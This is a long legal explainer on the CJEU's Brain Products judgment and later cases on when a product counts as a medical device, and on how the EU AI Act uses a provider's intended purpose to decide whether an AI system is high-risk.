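# The Brain Products ruling (C-219/11) and intended purpose in the EU AI Act

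## What did the Court decide in Brain Products, and why?

*Brain Products GmbH v BioSemi VOF* (Case C-219/11) is a 2012 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, about a machine that records electrical signals from the human body. The Court held that a product for investigating a physiological process, such as a heartbeat or the brain's response to a sound, is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. The law can therefore treat two nearly identical machines differently, depending on what their makers sell them for. In legal terms, a product's "intended purpose" is the use its maker intends for it, as shown in the maker's instructions, sales material and documentation. The EU AI Act, the Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, also uses intended purpose to decide which AI systems are subject to its main safety duties.

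Purpose matters this much because EU product law works by category. Each regulated category has its own requirements, and before selling a product, its maker must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the product meets them, and put the CE mark on it. The maker may run this check alone for some products, while an outside company, called a notified body, takes part for others. In *Schmitt*, a 2017 case about the German inspection company TÜV, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body for medical devices has no general duty to make unannounced inspections or examine devices, although it must act on evidence that a device may not comply. A product outside the medical category may still need a CE mark under another law, as electrical goods do, but its maker avoids the clinical evaluation and the other requirements specific to medical devices.

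In Germany, competitors can enforce these rules, so a company that has paid for certification can sue a rival that has not. The Bundesgerichtshof (2010), the country's highest civil court, explained that a medical device may go on sale there only with a CE mark, and that a seller who breaks this rule generally also commits unfair competition.

### The machine and the lawsuit

BioSemi, a Dutch partnership, made and sold a system called ActiveTwo. Covington's *CJEU Clarifies Medical Device Borderline* (2012) described it as a "biopotential measurement system" that records signals from the brain, the heart and the muscles. Hospitals routinely take the same measurements, called EEG, ECG and EMG, but BioSemi's customers were mainly researchers, especially in cognitive science. According to BioSemi's website, quoted in Harrer's *When do I need a medical product* (2019), a guide for the treadmill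 manufacturer h/p/cosmos, the products were for "research applications only" and BioSemi did not design or intend them for diagnosing or treating disease. ActiveTwo had no CE mark as a medical device.

Brain Products, a competitor that makes hardware and software for medical technology, sued in Hamburg. It wanted an injunction, information about BioSemi's sales activity and a declaration that BioSemi owed damages. It argued that ActiveTwo was a medical device regardless of its intended use, so BioSemi was breaking the law by selling it uncertified and misleading buyers by advertising it. BioSemi replied that the manufacturer decides what a product is for, and that it did not matter whether someone could convert ActiveTwo into a diagnostic machine. It also had a letter from the Dutch health authority, which thought the system needed no certificate, and it argued that a German ban would obstruct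 the free movement of goods.

Much turned on a short list. Directive 93/42, the medical devices law then in force, defined a medical device in Article 1(2)(a) as an article that the manufacturer intends for use on human beings for one of four groups of purposes. The directive set them out as dashes, which lawyers call indents, and the legal database Lexploria reproduces them in a 2025 judgment of the Court. In substance they are:

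- diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, treating or easing disease
- diagnosing, monitoring, treating, easing or compensating for an injury or handicap
- investigating, replacing or modifying the anatomy or a physiological process
- controlling conception

The first two indents mention disease and injury, but the third does not. A psychologist who records a volunteer's brain waves is investigating a physiological process, even if the volunteer is healthy.

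The Hamburg appeal court accepted this in 2009. It found that ActiveTwo met every written element of the third indent, but dismissed the claim because it thought the definition also contained an unwritten requirement that the product be for a medical purpose. Brain Products appealed to the Bundesgerichtshof, which stayed the case in April 2011 and asked the Court of Justice whether an article that the manufacturer intends for investigating a physiological process in humans is a medical device only when it is directed at a medical purpose.

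### Why the German judges doubted it

The Bundesgerichtshof's *Messgerät* (2011), the order that referred the question, contains a serious argument for the answer the Court later rejected.

The German judges thought it circular to argue from the name that a medical device must be medical, because the directive defines "medical device" as whatever its four indents cover. Those indents include things that are not medical in any ordinary sense. A breast implant falls under the third indent, though it may serve only to change how someone looks. A diaphragm falls under the fourth, though it prevents pregnancy, which is not a disease. The structure of the definition therefore counted clearly against an unwritten medical requirement.

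The directive also refers to patients in several places. The Bundesgerichtshof answered that people who see a doctor about contraception or have cosmetic surgery are patients too. This is true, but it does not help much with ActiveTwo, because a student who wears an electrode cap for a psychology experiment is not a patient in either the narrow or the wide sense.

The stronger objection concerned the manufacturer's power to decide whether the directive applied. The judges accepted that a manufacturer's labelling, instructions and advertising determine whether a product meets one of the four indents. But they saw no reason to let a manufacturer that had declared a purpose on the list avoid the directive by adding "but not for medicine". The directive was meant to give patients, users and third parties a high level of protection, and the judges wrote that this protection should not be at the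 manufacturer's disposal. They also did not accept that researchers needed more flexible equipment than the medical rules allow, since the directive exempted devices undergoing clinical investigation but not research in general.

### What the Court held

The Court sided with Hamburg on 22 November 2012. *Messgerät II* (2013), the Bundesgerichtshof judgment that later closed the case, sets out the binding operative part of the Court's ruling. In translation, it states that under Article 1(2)(a), third indent, an object that its manufacturer conceived for use on human beings to investigate a physiological process is a "medical device" only if it is intended for a medical purpose.

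That sentence does not specify whose intention counts, but the directive's definition refers to the manufacturer's. Article 1(2)(g) defines intended purpose by the labelling, the instructions for use and the promotional material.

The holding covers only products for *investigating* a physiological process, which is narrower than people sometimes claim. The first two indents did not need it, because treating a disease or compensating for an injury is already a medical aim. The holding also does not cover cosmetic implants and contraceptives, the German court's best counterexamples, so the Court could require a medical purpose for a research amplifier without excluding diaphragms from the directive. The words "only if" make a medical purpose necessary but not sufficient. Cuatrecasas' *Is my product a medical device?* (2026) explains that in *Diagramm Halbach*, a July 2026 case about hospital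 wristbands, the Court also required the product to objectively perform a medical function.

### The reasons

The Court's textual argument largely takes the directive's title and its references to patients at face value, as signs that the whole law is about medicine. These signs are weak on their own, for the reasons the German judges gave. Recital 6 of Directive 2007/47, which amended the 1993 directive, gave the Court stronger support. (A recital is a passage in the preamble to an EU law. It creates no duties, but courts use it to interpret the articles.) Under Recital 6, which the European Commission (2020) reproduces in guidance on medical software, software in its own right is a medical device when it is "specifically intended by the manufacturer" for one or more of the medical purposes in the definition. General-purpose software is not a medical device, even when someone uses it in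 a healthcare setting. For example, a spreadsheet does not become a medical device when a hospital uses it to track blood pressure.

For software, the EU legislature had therefore already rejected the test that Brain Products wanted. If actual use in a hospital is not enough to make software a medical device, the mere possibility of such use can hardly be. ActiveTwo was largely hardware, but it would be odd for the rule to differ for hardware that performs the same function. Recital 6 does not quite settle the matter, though, because it refers to the medical purposes "set out in the definition". One could take this to mean that everything on the list, including the investigation of physiological processes, is medical by definition. On that reading, the recital does not help BioSemi. The better reply is probably the practical one that the Court gave, using sports equipment as an example.

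Many sports goods measure how organs work but have no medical use. In Harrer's loose translation, the Court reasoned that if such equipment counted as a medical product, it would have to go through a certification process "which would not be justifiable". For example, a treadmill's heart-rate monitor investigates a physiological process, so a literal reading of the third indent would make it a medical device.

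The Bundesgerichtshof had anticipated this problem and thought it could exclude gym equipment by reading "investigation" narrowly. On that reading, a pulse watch that serves only to improve someone's training has no investigative purpose, and a face scanner at a security gate examines anatomy only to establish identity. This works, but only by considering what the measurement is for. The narrow reading therefore already depends on purpose, and the Court's test has the advantage of making that explicit.

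According to Harrer's guide, a treadmill with a heart-rate sensor is a sports device when it serves fitness testing of healthy users, and a medical device when it serves stress tests on people with suspected heart disease. The guide comes from a company that sells treadmills, but this distinction follows readily from the ruling.

The remaining reason was the free movement of goods, which Mondaq's *Court of Justice clarifies meaning of medical device* reports alongside the sports example. Before the directive, each member state had its own health rules for devices, and the rules differed a good deal. The directive was meant to harmonise them so that medical devices could circulate freely in the single market, according to the Advocate General's Opinion in the later software case *Snitem*, published by Droit-Technologie (2017). Compulsory certification itself restricts trade, and the protection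 of health justifies it only where the manufacturer intends a medical use. The German judges also thought that a ban on ActiveTwo would restrict trade between member states, but they considered the restriction justified to protect human health. The disagreement was therefore over whether an uncertified research instrument threatens health enough to justify restricting trade in it.

### The Advocate General's reservation

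Before the Court ruled, Advocate General Paolo Mengozzi published an Opinion, which advised the judges but did not bind them. He reached the same result as the Court later did, but added a safeguard to prevent abuse. As William Fry's *Advocate General Clarifies Definition of Medical Devices* summarises it, a product that by its very nature is solely for medical purposes counts as a medical device even if its manufacturer does not describe it as one. For example, a company could not avoid the medical device rules by describing a heart pacemaker as an ornament.

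Several trade reports wrongly attribute these words to the Court. For example, Building Better Healthcare's *Court ruling on medical device classification closes regulatory loophole* (2012) quotes the safeguard at length and introduces it with "the ruling states". Yet the same article ends with a comment from Maria Isabel Manley, a lawyer at Bristows, who warned that it "remains to be seen" how courts would treat a product that is clearly for medical use only but whose manufacturer does not describe it that way. If the ruling had contained the safeguard, that question would have been settled. Hospital Pharmacy Europe correctly reported that the Court followed the Opinion in its result and left this situation open. The operative part contains no such safeguard.

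The long quotations in Building Better Healthcare record how Mengozzi answered the worry about protection. He expected the safeguard to matter rarely, because medical institutions consistently buy only certified products. He also pointed out that general safety rules, including those on electrical equipment and electromagnetic interference, still apply to products outside the directive. Some of these rules are stricter than the medical ones. A medical device may carry significant risks if its benefits outweigh them, whereas most other regimes don't allow this trade-off and require the maker to minimise risk. This answer is reasonable for the volunteer in the electrode cap, whose main danger is presumably a badly built amplifier, but weaker for a patient whose doctor relies on a reading from a machine that nobody has tested for diagnosis.

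### How the case ended

The Bundesgerichtshof dismissed Brain Products' appeal on 18 April 2013, eight years after the first Hamburg judgment, and ordered the company to pay the costs. The judges had argued the opposite in 2011, but they now applied the Court's test and found that BioSemi's labelling, instructions and advertising excluded medical use clearly enough (paragraph 11).

They asked how the intended audience would understand those materials. BioSemi addressed scientists who know electrophysiology, not ordinary clinic staff, and these scientists would see at once that ActiveTwo was only for observing the body outside any context of illness or health care. Brain Products objected that other employees often buy the equipment. The Bundesgerichtshof rejected this objection because, in its experience, nobody orders such a system without consulting the people who will use it (paragraphs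 13 and 14).

The German judges also added their own limit. If a product could serve both medical and non-medical purposes, its manufacturer may restrict it to the non-medical ones, but the restriction must be unambiguous and not arbitrary. In particular, a non-medical use must be readily conceivable (paragraph 12). This limit partly achieves what Mengozzi wanted from his safeguard, but it is not binding outside Germany.

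BioSemi's restriction easily passed the test, since nothing suggested that it was scientifically untenable or contradictory. The appeal court had also found, without challenge, that ActiveTwo as sold was not suitable for diagnosis or therapy. To use it for either, a buyer would have needed the technical knowledge to install a conversion program and then add diagnostic software from other companies (paragraph 15). The German judges therefore did not have to decide the case of a device that is sold ready for clinical use with a label forbidding that use.

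## How far can a manufacturer's own words settle the question?

A manufacturer can easily sell software that is ready for clinical use under a label that forbids it. A program that warns of drug overdoses works the same way whether its maker calls it a clinical tool or a teaching aid. In the case that led to the Court's first judgment on stand-alone medical software, however, the maker wanted its product to count as a medical device.

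### Software that checks a prescription

Philips France sold a program called ICCA for intensive care and anaesthesia. According to *When Does Stand-Alone Software Qualify as a Medical Device* (Minssen, Mimler and Mak), a doctor entered the patient's data and the drug under consideration, and the program reported contraindications (reasons not to give this patient the drug), interactions with other drugs and the correct dose. ICCA had a CE mark as a medical device, but a 2014 French decree required prescription software to have a second, national certificate.

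Philips and Snitem, a trade association for device makers, asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul the decree. They argued that a member state may not obstruct a medical device that already has a CE mark. This argument depended on ICCA being a medical device, so the industry argued for the stricter category. The French government replied that the program was closer to a database of patient records and drug prices.

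The Court of Justice's judgment of 7 December 2017 in *Snitem* (Case C-329/16) favoured the industry. The Court cited *Brain Products* for the rule that use in a medical context is not enough and that the purpose the manufacturer defines must be specifically medical. It held that software has such a purpose if it compares a patient's data with the drugs the doctor is considering to detect contraindications, interactions or excessive doses. This excludes software that only archives, collects and transmits data, or that merely tells the doctor a drug's generic name or repeats the contraindications in the drug maker's instructions. ICCA, the program in dispute, produced new information about a particular patient, and it did not matter that the program never acted on anyone's body.

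The Court also accepted that part of a product can be a medical device. If a hospital program has one module that checks doses and another that handles billing, only the first needs the CE mark, and the manufacturer has to identify the boundary between them.

Minssen and colleagues concluded that the manufacturer's intended purpose remained the most important factor. That matches what the Court said, but the Court inferred ICCA's medical objective from what the program did with patient data, without examining its label or brochures. It could do so safely because Philips had put a CE mark on ICCA and was itself arguing that the program was a medical device. The manufacturer's claims agreed with the product's function, so *Snitem* gives little guidance on which would prevail if they conflicted.

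### The problem of disclaimers

The Medical Devices Regulation (Regulation 2017/745) has applied since 26 May 2021 in place of the old directive. It defines a medical device by "specific medical purposes", a phrase missing from the directive's definition. As Cuatrecasas sets out, Article 2(12) still takes the intended purpose from the label, the instructions for use and promotional material, but adds sales materials and statements and the clinical evaluation, in which the manufacturer assesses the clinical evidence for the device.

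The manufacturer controls the content of all of these. Ludvigsen, Nagaraja and Daly (2021), in *When Is Software a Medical Device?*, argued that this allows any manufacturer, especially of software, to circumvent the Regulation. If a company states that its app is not for diagnosis or treatment, the app falls outside the Regulation, even if doctors and patients use it for those purposes and the same app with a different label would be a medical device. They thought the legislators could not have wanted this, because a law that companies can escape by writing one sentence would not achieve its aims.

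No one has to check that sentence before the product goes on sale, either. Notified bodies assess the products that manufacturers bring to them, and, as Ludvigsen and colleagues point out, bringing a product to one is much like admitting that it is a medical device. Manufacturers have a good reason to avoid doing so. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment falls at least into class IIa, the second of four risk classes, and a notified body must take part in the conformity assessment for that class and above. If a wrong decision could kill someone, the software falls into the highest class.

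They propose giving "intention" a wider meaning. "Direct intention" comes from the manufacturer's statements, including marketing, internal documents that regulators can demand, informal remarks by company representatives and the tags that help people find an app in a search. "Indirect intention" comes from what the software can do. A regulator would ask whether it gathers data relevant to a medical purpose, such as biometric data or health records, whether it analyses personal data to reach medical results, and whether its makers designed it to replace an existing medical device. If the two kinds of intention conflict, the one that points to a medical device would prevail, so a disclaimer would not outweigh evidence of what the software does.

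Under this framework, a capable program would still have to serve one of the purposes listed in the Regulation to count as a medical device, and generic software that nobody has adapted for medicine would stay outside. Ludvigsen and colleagues also limited the framework to software, which can have hidden functions that a scalpel or a syringe cannot.

They presented the framework as a way to give manufacturers more clarity and certainty, and did not discuss whether it might give them less. In borderline cases it probably would, because a manufacturer knows what it has printed on the box but can less easily predict what a regulator will think its software is capable of. For example, a running app that records a user's pulse gathers data relevant to heart disease. That could establish indirect intention, and the maker would then have to argue that the app does not serve a medical purpose. The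 Court in *Brain Products* wanted to spare makers of sports equipment this kind of trouble.

The comparison with existing medical devices adds to the uncertainty. If software counts as a medical device because it can do what a certified product does, its status could change when a competitor certifies something similar, even if its own maker changes nothing. Ludvigsen and colleagues also left open, in a footnote, whether regulators have the expertise to assess software themselves. They looked for information on how national authorities had used their powers under the old directive and found none.

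The framework is also hard to reconcile with Article 2(12), which refers to data that the manufacturer supplies. A program's capabilities are not obviously data of that kind. The framework's "indirect intention" is closer to a test of capability, and a court that adopted it would go well beyond the definition.

A narrower answer to the objection, and one that fits the wording better, is that Article 2(12) covers the manufacturer's sales material as well as its label, so a court can read a disclaimer together with everything else the company tells its customers. A company that writes "not a medical device" in small print but advertises that its app detects irregular heartbeats has still stated a medical use. German guidance for companies from Digitalzentrum Chemnitz similarly says that a disclaimer alone will usually not be enough if the product's actual functions, its public presentation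 or the way it guides users suggest medical use.

Under this approach, a disclaimer works only if the company never promotes the medical use, which often means losing sales. The company loses fewer sales when customers can discover the use themselves, as with a chatbot whose provider disclaims medical advice.

### Products without a medical purpose

Legislators used Annex XVI of the Regulation to cover some groups of products even though they have no intended medical purpose. Citeline's *Non-Medical Brain Stimulation Devices* counts six types. In substance, they are non-corrective contact lenses; implants and similar products that change the anatomy; skin fillers; liposuction equipment; lasers and similar equipment for treating the skin; and brain stimulators.

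A brain stimulator sends electric currents or magnetic fields through the skull to change the activity of neurons. A clinic might use one to treat depression, while a company might sell a similar machine to healthy people who hope to concentrate better. The risks to the brain are much the same, so it makes little sense for the safety rules to depend on which use the manufacturer intends. A manufacturer cannot avoid the Regulation by declaring a non-medical purpose for a product on the list.

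This method gives manufacturers more certainty than a general test of capability, because they can read the list. But it protects people only from dangers that legislators have thought of. Most software is not on the list, and neither is an instrument such as BioSemi's ActiveTwo, which records signals from the brain without stimulating it. *AI Robotics in Healthcare* describes a similar gap, which it considers problematic. Wellness apps that give nutrition tips or store a user's weight or pulse are not medical devices, and no other special EU regulation protects their users.

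### The hospital wristbands

The Court considered the manufacturer's own words again on 2 July 2026 in *Diagramm Halbach* (Case C-427/24). Osborne Clarke's *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026) gives the fullest account. In June 2023 the German company Diagramm Halbach sold a nursing service two types of blank plastic identification wristbands made by Zebra Technologies. The buyer could print a patient's name, date of birth or barcode on them. The wristbands had no CE mark as medical devices.

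In its promotional material, Zebra said that good wristbands help staff check the "five rights" of medication: the right patient, drug, dose, time and route. It also gave figures on medical errors and their costs and, according to the law firm Sidley Austin (2026), claimed that medication errors were the third-leading cause of death.

The Wettbewerbszentrale, a German association against unfair competition, sued for an injunction, arguing that the wristbands were medical devices and that Diagramm Halbach, as a distributor, should have checked for a CE mark. This time the claimant, rather than the manufacturer, relied on the manufacturer's words. The regional court in Bochum asked the Court of Justice whether Zebra's advertising contained an intended purpose under Article 2(12) and, if so, whether the blank wristbands were medical devices.

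The Court began with the advertising, which in principle counted because it came from the manufacturer and appeared in one of the places that Article 2(12) lists. But only information about the product's use is decisive. The Court treated the error statistics and the general remarks about patient safety as background meant to promote sales. The use Zebra described was identifying patients, which is not a medical purpose.

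The Court then required the product to be objectively capable of performing one of the medical functions in Article 2(1). It contrasted this with EU law on medicines, under which a substance can be a medicine solely because of how its seller presents it. The law firm Heuking's *Patient Wristbands as Medical Devices or Mere Identification Tools?* (2026) reports that the requirement also had a practical reason, since some manufacturers might put a medical CE mark on a product purely for marketing. The Bochum court had observed that some makers of similar wristbands had apparently done this.

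Taylor Wessing (2025) had described this second requirement before the ruling, writing that a device must have a medical purpose and also perform a specifically medical function.

The wristbands performed no such function. The Court pointed out that a nameplate, a badge or a copy of an identity document would identify a patient just as well. In paragraph 38, which Cuatrecasas quotes, the Court concluded that a wristband as such has "no direct influence on diagnostic or therapeutic activities". A wristband may help a nurse avoid giving someone the wrong drug, but the nurse still has to choose and give the right one.

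The Wettbewerbszentrale also relied unsuccessfully on *Snitem*. The software in that case, ICCA, processed a patient's data and gave the doctor new information, whereas a blank wristband does neither. Heuking applies the same distinction to AI programs that transcribe conversations between doctors and patients. Such a program is a medical device if it uses patient data to recommend a treatment, but not if it only documents the conversation.

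Diagramm Halbach benefited from the wristbands being blank. Sidley Austin notes that the possibility of later printing did not change their classification at the time of supply. The outcome was similar for ActiveTwo, which buyers could also adapt after the sale. But the Court did not explain what printed information, if any, would have made the wristbands medical devices. Osborne Clarke considers the status of wristbands already printed with clinical data, and of the products in Annex XVI, to be an open question.

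### Does the function test stop disclaimers?

Several law firms read *Diagramm Halbach* as answering the circumvention objection. Heuking calls the function test a "corrective in both directions" that stops manufacturers from avoiding the Regulation by not mentioning a medical purpose. Bird & Bird's *Is Your Healthcare AI Tool a Medical Device?* likewise warns that a company cannot avoid the rules by calling its product an administrative tool if the product objectively supports diagnosis or treatment decisions.

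These conclusions do not follow from the test as the firms state it. Bird & Bird writes that a product is a medical device "only if" its manufacturer intends a medical purpose and the product is objectively capable of achieving it. A second necessary condition can narrow the category but not widen it. A program that can detect overdoses may meet the second condition, but if its maker has not stated a medical purpose, it fails the first and is not a medical device under this test.

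Osborne Clarke writes, more carefully, that removing medical language from a product that falls within Article 2(1) does not take the product outside the Regulation. But Article 2(1) requires the manufacturer to intend the product for a medical purpose, so the dispute is about whether the product still falls within that article once the language is removed.

The Court did not need to resolve this dispute, because the wristbands failed both parts of the test. Zebra's advertising had, if anything, claimed too much for a simple product, and the concern about CE marks as a marketing tool is also about exaggeration. The accounts by Osborne Clarke, Heuking, Cuatrecasas and Sidley Austin report no ruling on a product that can perform a medical function but has no stated medical purpose. The firms' statements about disclaimers are therefore best treated as predictions about a future case.

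There is some support for the prediction. According to Osborne Clarke, the Court held that one must read the manufacturer's information as its recipient would, and that this information cannot determine the intended purpose by itself. A court could therefore use a product's function as evidence of what its maker really intends.

Instructions for use make a medical purpose easier to identify. If a manual tells a doctor to enter a patient's weight and a drug to receive an overdose warning, it describes a medical use, even if it also disclaims one. The Court also confirmed that the lack of a clinical evaluation does not by itself exclude a product from the Regulation, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the Regulation just by not carrying one out.

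Annex XVI lists brain stimulators for healthy users, which is a reason to doubt that capability alone makes a product a medical device. Such a stimulator may be physically capable of treating patients. If that were enough, many brain stimulators would already have been covered, and legislators would have had less need to list them. The listing is not conclusive, since legislators may have wanted to remove any uncertainty, but it fits better with a definition in which the manufacturer's purpose still matters.

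*Brain Products* also conflicts with a rule that would classify products by capability alone. BioSemi could choose research over diagnosis as its product's intended purpose because research was a real use with real customers. Nothing in the accounts of *Diagramm Halbach* suggests that the Court has removed this choice. A manufacturer is in a much weaker position if its product has no plausible use outside medicine. Mengozzi's reservation would have covered that situation in 2012, but *Diagramm Halbach* did not decide it.

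## How does the AI Act use intended purpose to decide what is high-risk?

The AI Act gives providers much the same choice that BioSemi had. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. What the provider intends the system for largely determines whether it is "high-risk", the category that carries the Act's main safety and documentation duties. Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be AI in a product regulated by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device or a lift, or it can be intended for a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment. In the European Commission's online checklist, *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, providers settle the intended purpose before they consider either possibility.

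The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026 and August 2027, but the technical standards that providers need were late. In July 2026 legislators postponed the duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had by then missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards. A system already on the market when the duties begin stays exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

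The most detailed reading of Article 6 is in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026. The compliance site datalawgy pointed out in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* that the Act had required the Commission to issue guidelines by 2 February. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them. The consultation ran until 23 July, and the compliance vendor Secure Privacy says the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published one by early December. The draft predates the final text of the Omnibus, so parts of it are out of date.

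### What counts as the intended purpose

Article 3(12) of the AI Act closely resembles the definition in Article 2(12) of the Medical Devices Regulation.

| | Medical Devices Regulation | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose intention counts | The manufacturer's | The provider's |
| Material for customers | Label, instructions for use, promotional and sales materials, statements | The same, without the label |
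| Material for regulators | Clinical evaluation | Technical documentation |
| Circumstances of use | Not mentioned | "specific context and conditions of use" |

The AI Act's reference to context matters because the same software can be used in many settings. A program that summarises documents may be harmless in a marketing department but could be high-risk if it helps officials examine asylum applications, since Annex III covers some systems used for that task. The provider therefore has to describe what the program does and where and how it expects people to use it.

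An authority can compare a provider's sales material with its technical documentation. If engineers tested a program on job applicants' CVs, the documentation should record this, even if the sales material describes the program as a text tool. But the Act requires technical documentation only for high-risk systems, so a provider that has classified its program as ordinary software may have none. The authority would then have to rely mostly on what the provider told its customers.

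For Annex III, the European Commission's draft treats the intended purpose as the only relevant factor, so a program sold for ranking job applicants would be high-risk even if it were useless. The draft has no equivalent of the function test that the Court applied to hospital wristbands six weeks later in *Diagramm Halbach*.

People also use software in ways its provider did not intend. Article 3(13) calls this "reasonably foreseeable misuse" if one can expect it from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose, as the European Commission points out, so it does not in itself make a system high-risk. But if a system is already high-risk, Article 9 requires its provider to assess and reduce the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as those of the intended use. For example, a provider that sells software for ranking applicants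 for warehouse jobs has to consider that employers may use it to choose managers. A provider whose system is not high-risk has no such duty, however easily it can foresee the misuse. The draft is stricter, though, on providers that present a system as suitable for almost anything.

Legislators can also base a rule on a system's capabilities. In the Omnibus, the European Union banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Since 2 December 2026, the ban has applied to providers that intend their systems for this purpose. It also applies if a system's capabilities make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards, so a provider cannot avoid the ban by stating another purpose. Article 6 has no comparable wording for the uses in Annex III, which makes it harder to argue that a system is high-risk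 merely because it is capable of one of them.

### AI in regulated products

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or its provider must intend it as a safety component of such a product. Second, the relevant law must require a third-party conformity assessment of the product, which usually involves a notified body.

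For medical AI, the question in *Brain Products* therefore comes first. Suppose a company sells a program that uses AI to find signs of epilepsy in EEG recordings. If the company intends it for diagnosis, the program is a medical device that a notified body must assess, so it is high-risk under the AI Act. If the company sells similar software to psychologists who study attention in healthy volunteers, the software is not a medical device and cannot become high-risk by this route. A medical device in the lowest class usually does not become high-risk this way either, because its manufacturer can assess it without a notified body.

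Article 6(1) does not extend the laws in Annex I to new products, as the European Commission's draft confirms. Any gap in the definition of a medical device, such as the one for wellness apps, therefore carries over into Article 6(1).

The provider has less control over what counts as a safety component. An AI system qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. One of the European Commission's examples is a system that controls the timing of lift doors. Even if the provider intends it only to make the lift more efficient, it is a safety component because a malfunction could injure someone.

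In the Omnibus, the European Union kept both tests and added three paragraphs to Article 6. Article 6(1a) excludes AI used solely for convenience, performance and other functions unrelated to safety. Article 6(1b) brings it back in if its failure would endanger health and safety. Under Article 6(1c), a product no longer meets the assessment condition if it needs outside assessment only because of risks other than health and safety, such as radio interference that does not affect health. Legislators did not change the rules on Annex III uses in Article 6(2) and 6(3).

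They also moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I, so machine makers will follow AI requirements in the machinery law instead of most of the AI Act. Medical devices stayed in Section A, so the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to them directly and form part of their existing conformity assessment. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where Section A laws already give equivalent protection, so that makers don't have to meet the same requirement twice. This could reduce work for makers of medical AI, but it would not change which devices are high-risk.

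### Sensitive uses

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses it lists in each area are high-risk, and most software in these areas is not.

Most entries describe systems "intended to be used" for a particular task, and the European Commission's draft equates this phrase with the intended purpose in Article 3(12). If the provider's purpose does not include a listed use, the system cannot be high-risk under Article 6(2). The provider has to classify the system before selling it, so whether anyone has used it yet makes no difference.

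Two similar programs can therefore end up in different categories, as in *Brain Products*. One of the draft's examples is a system that assesses companies' creditworthiness from their balance sheets and financial statements. That system is not high-risk, but one that assesses the creditworthiness of individuals is, even though both may use much the same statistical methods.

In the European Commission's view, human involvement does not change what a system is for, so a provider cannot take its system out of the high-risk category simply by requiring a person to review the results. Splitting the software into parts does not work either. If one module extracts qualifications from CVs and another scores them, the draft treats both as a single system. The same applies to AI agents that work together towards a listed use.

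### The exceptions

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system even though its purpose is on the list. The provider must intend the system to do at least one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the wording of a finished text
- detect patterns in past decisions or departures from them, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's grading, without replacing or influencing the original assessment unless a person properly reviews it
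- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing files or finding the relevant legal provisions

The European Commission interprets these exceptions narrowly. Scoring or ranking inputs involves a value judgement, so software that does this is not performing a merely procedural task. Software that recommends an outcome in a particular case does more than prepare for the decision.

None of the exceptions applies if the system profiles people, that is, automatically processes personal data to evaluate things like their performance at work, health or reliability. The draft's example is software that checks whether recruiters' decisions depart from the company's past practice. This software could qualify for the exception for detecting patterns, but it remains high-risk if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, because that is profiling.

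The provider decides whether an exception applies. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) warned in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that leaving providers and deployers (the organisations that use the systems) to measure risk could lead to "risk hacking", where companies classify their systems as less risky than they are to avoid regulation. They read Article 6(3) as requiring a concrete risk assessment, in which the four exceptions are signs that a system poses no significant risk. The European Commission's reading leaves providers less discretion, because it treats the four exceptions as exhaustive and allows no separate assessment of risk.

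A provider that relies on an exception must also document its reasoning before the sale, show it to the authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register. However, a provider needs no exception and has nothing to register if the purpose it describes for its product includes no listed use. Companies that want to avoid attention therefore have more to gain from writing the purpose carefully than from claiming an exception.

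### One program, sold in two ways

Suppose a software company builds a program that uses a language model to read documents and comment on them. It first sells the program to employers for ranking job applicants. Annex III lists the recruitment and selection of people, and the European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example. The program cannot qualify for an exception because it ranks people and evaluates them from their personal data. A softer product name would probably not help, since Cuatrecasas reports that the draft guidelines interpret the employment uses broadly and according to what a system does. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* gives employers a similar rule of thumb: a system that materially influences a decision about someone's career prospects is likely to be high-risk.

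The software company is the provider. It has to manage the program's risks, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation and instructions, and design the program so that people can oversee it. It also has to complete a conformity assessment, but it can do this without a notified body, since biometric systems are currently the only ones in Annex III that may need one. The employer is a deployer. It has to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the program, keep its logs and tell applicants that it is using the program.

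The company then sells the same program as a writing assistant. The manual, advertising and contracts describe drafting letters and reports, and they consistently exclude assessing job applicants. This version is not high-risk, so the high-risk duties do not apply to it, although the Act places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models.

An employer buys the assistant, adds its own hiring criteria, connects the program to its applications inbox and tells recruiters to interview the ten highest-ranked people. Under Article 25(1)(c), anyone who changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. The employer therefore takes on all the duties the software company had when it sold the program for ranking, including the conformity assessment, as well as a deployer's duties. The courts in *Brain Products* did not have to decide who would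 be responsible if a buyer converted ActiveTwo into a diagnostic machine, but the AI Act makes whoever changes a system's purpose in this way responsible.

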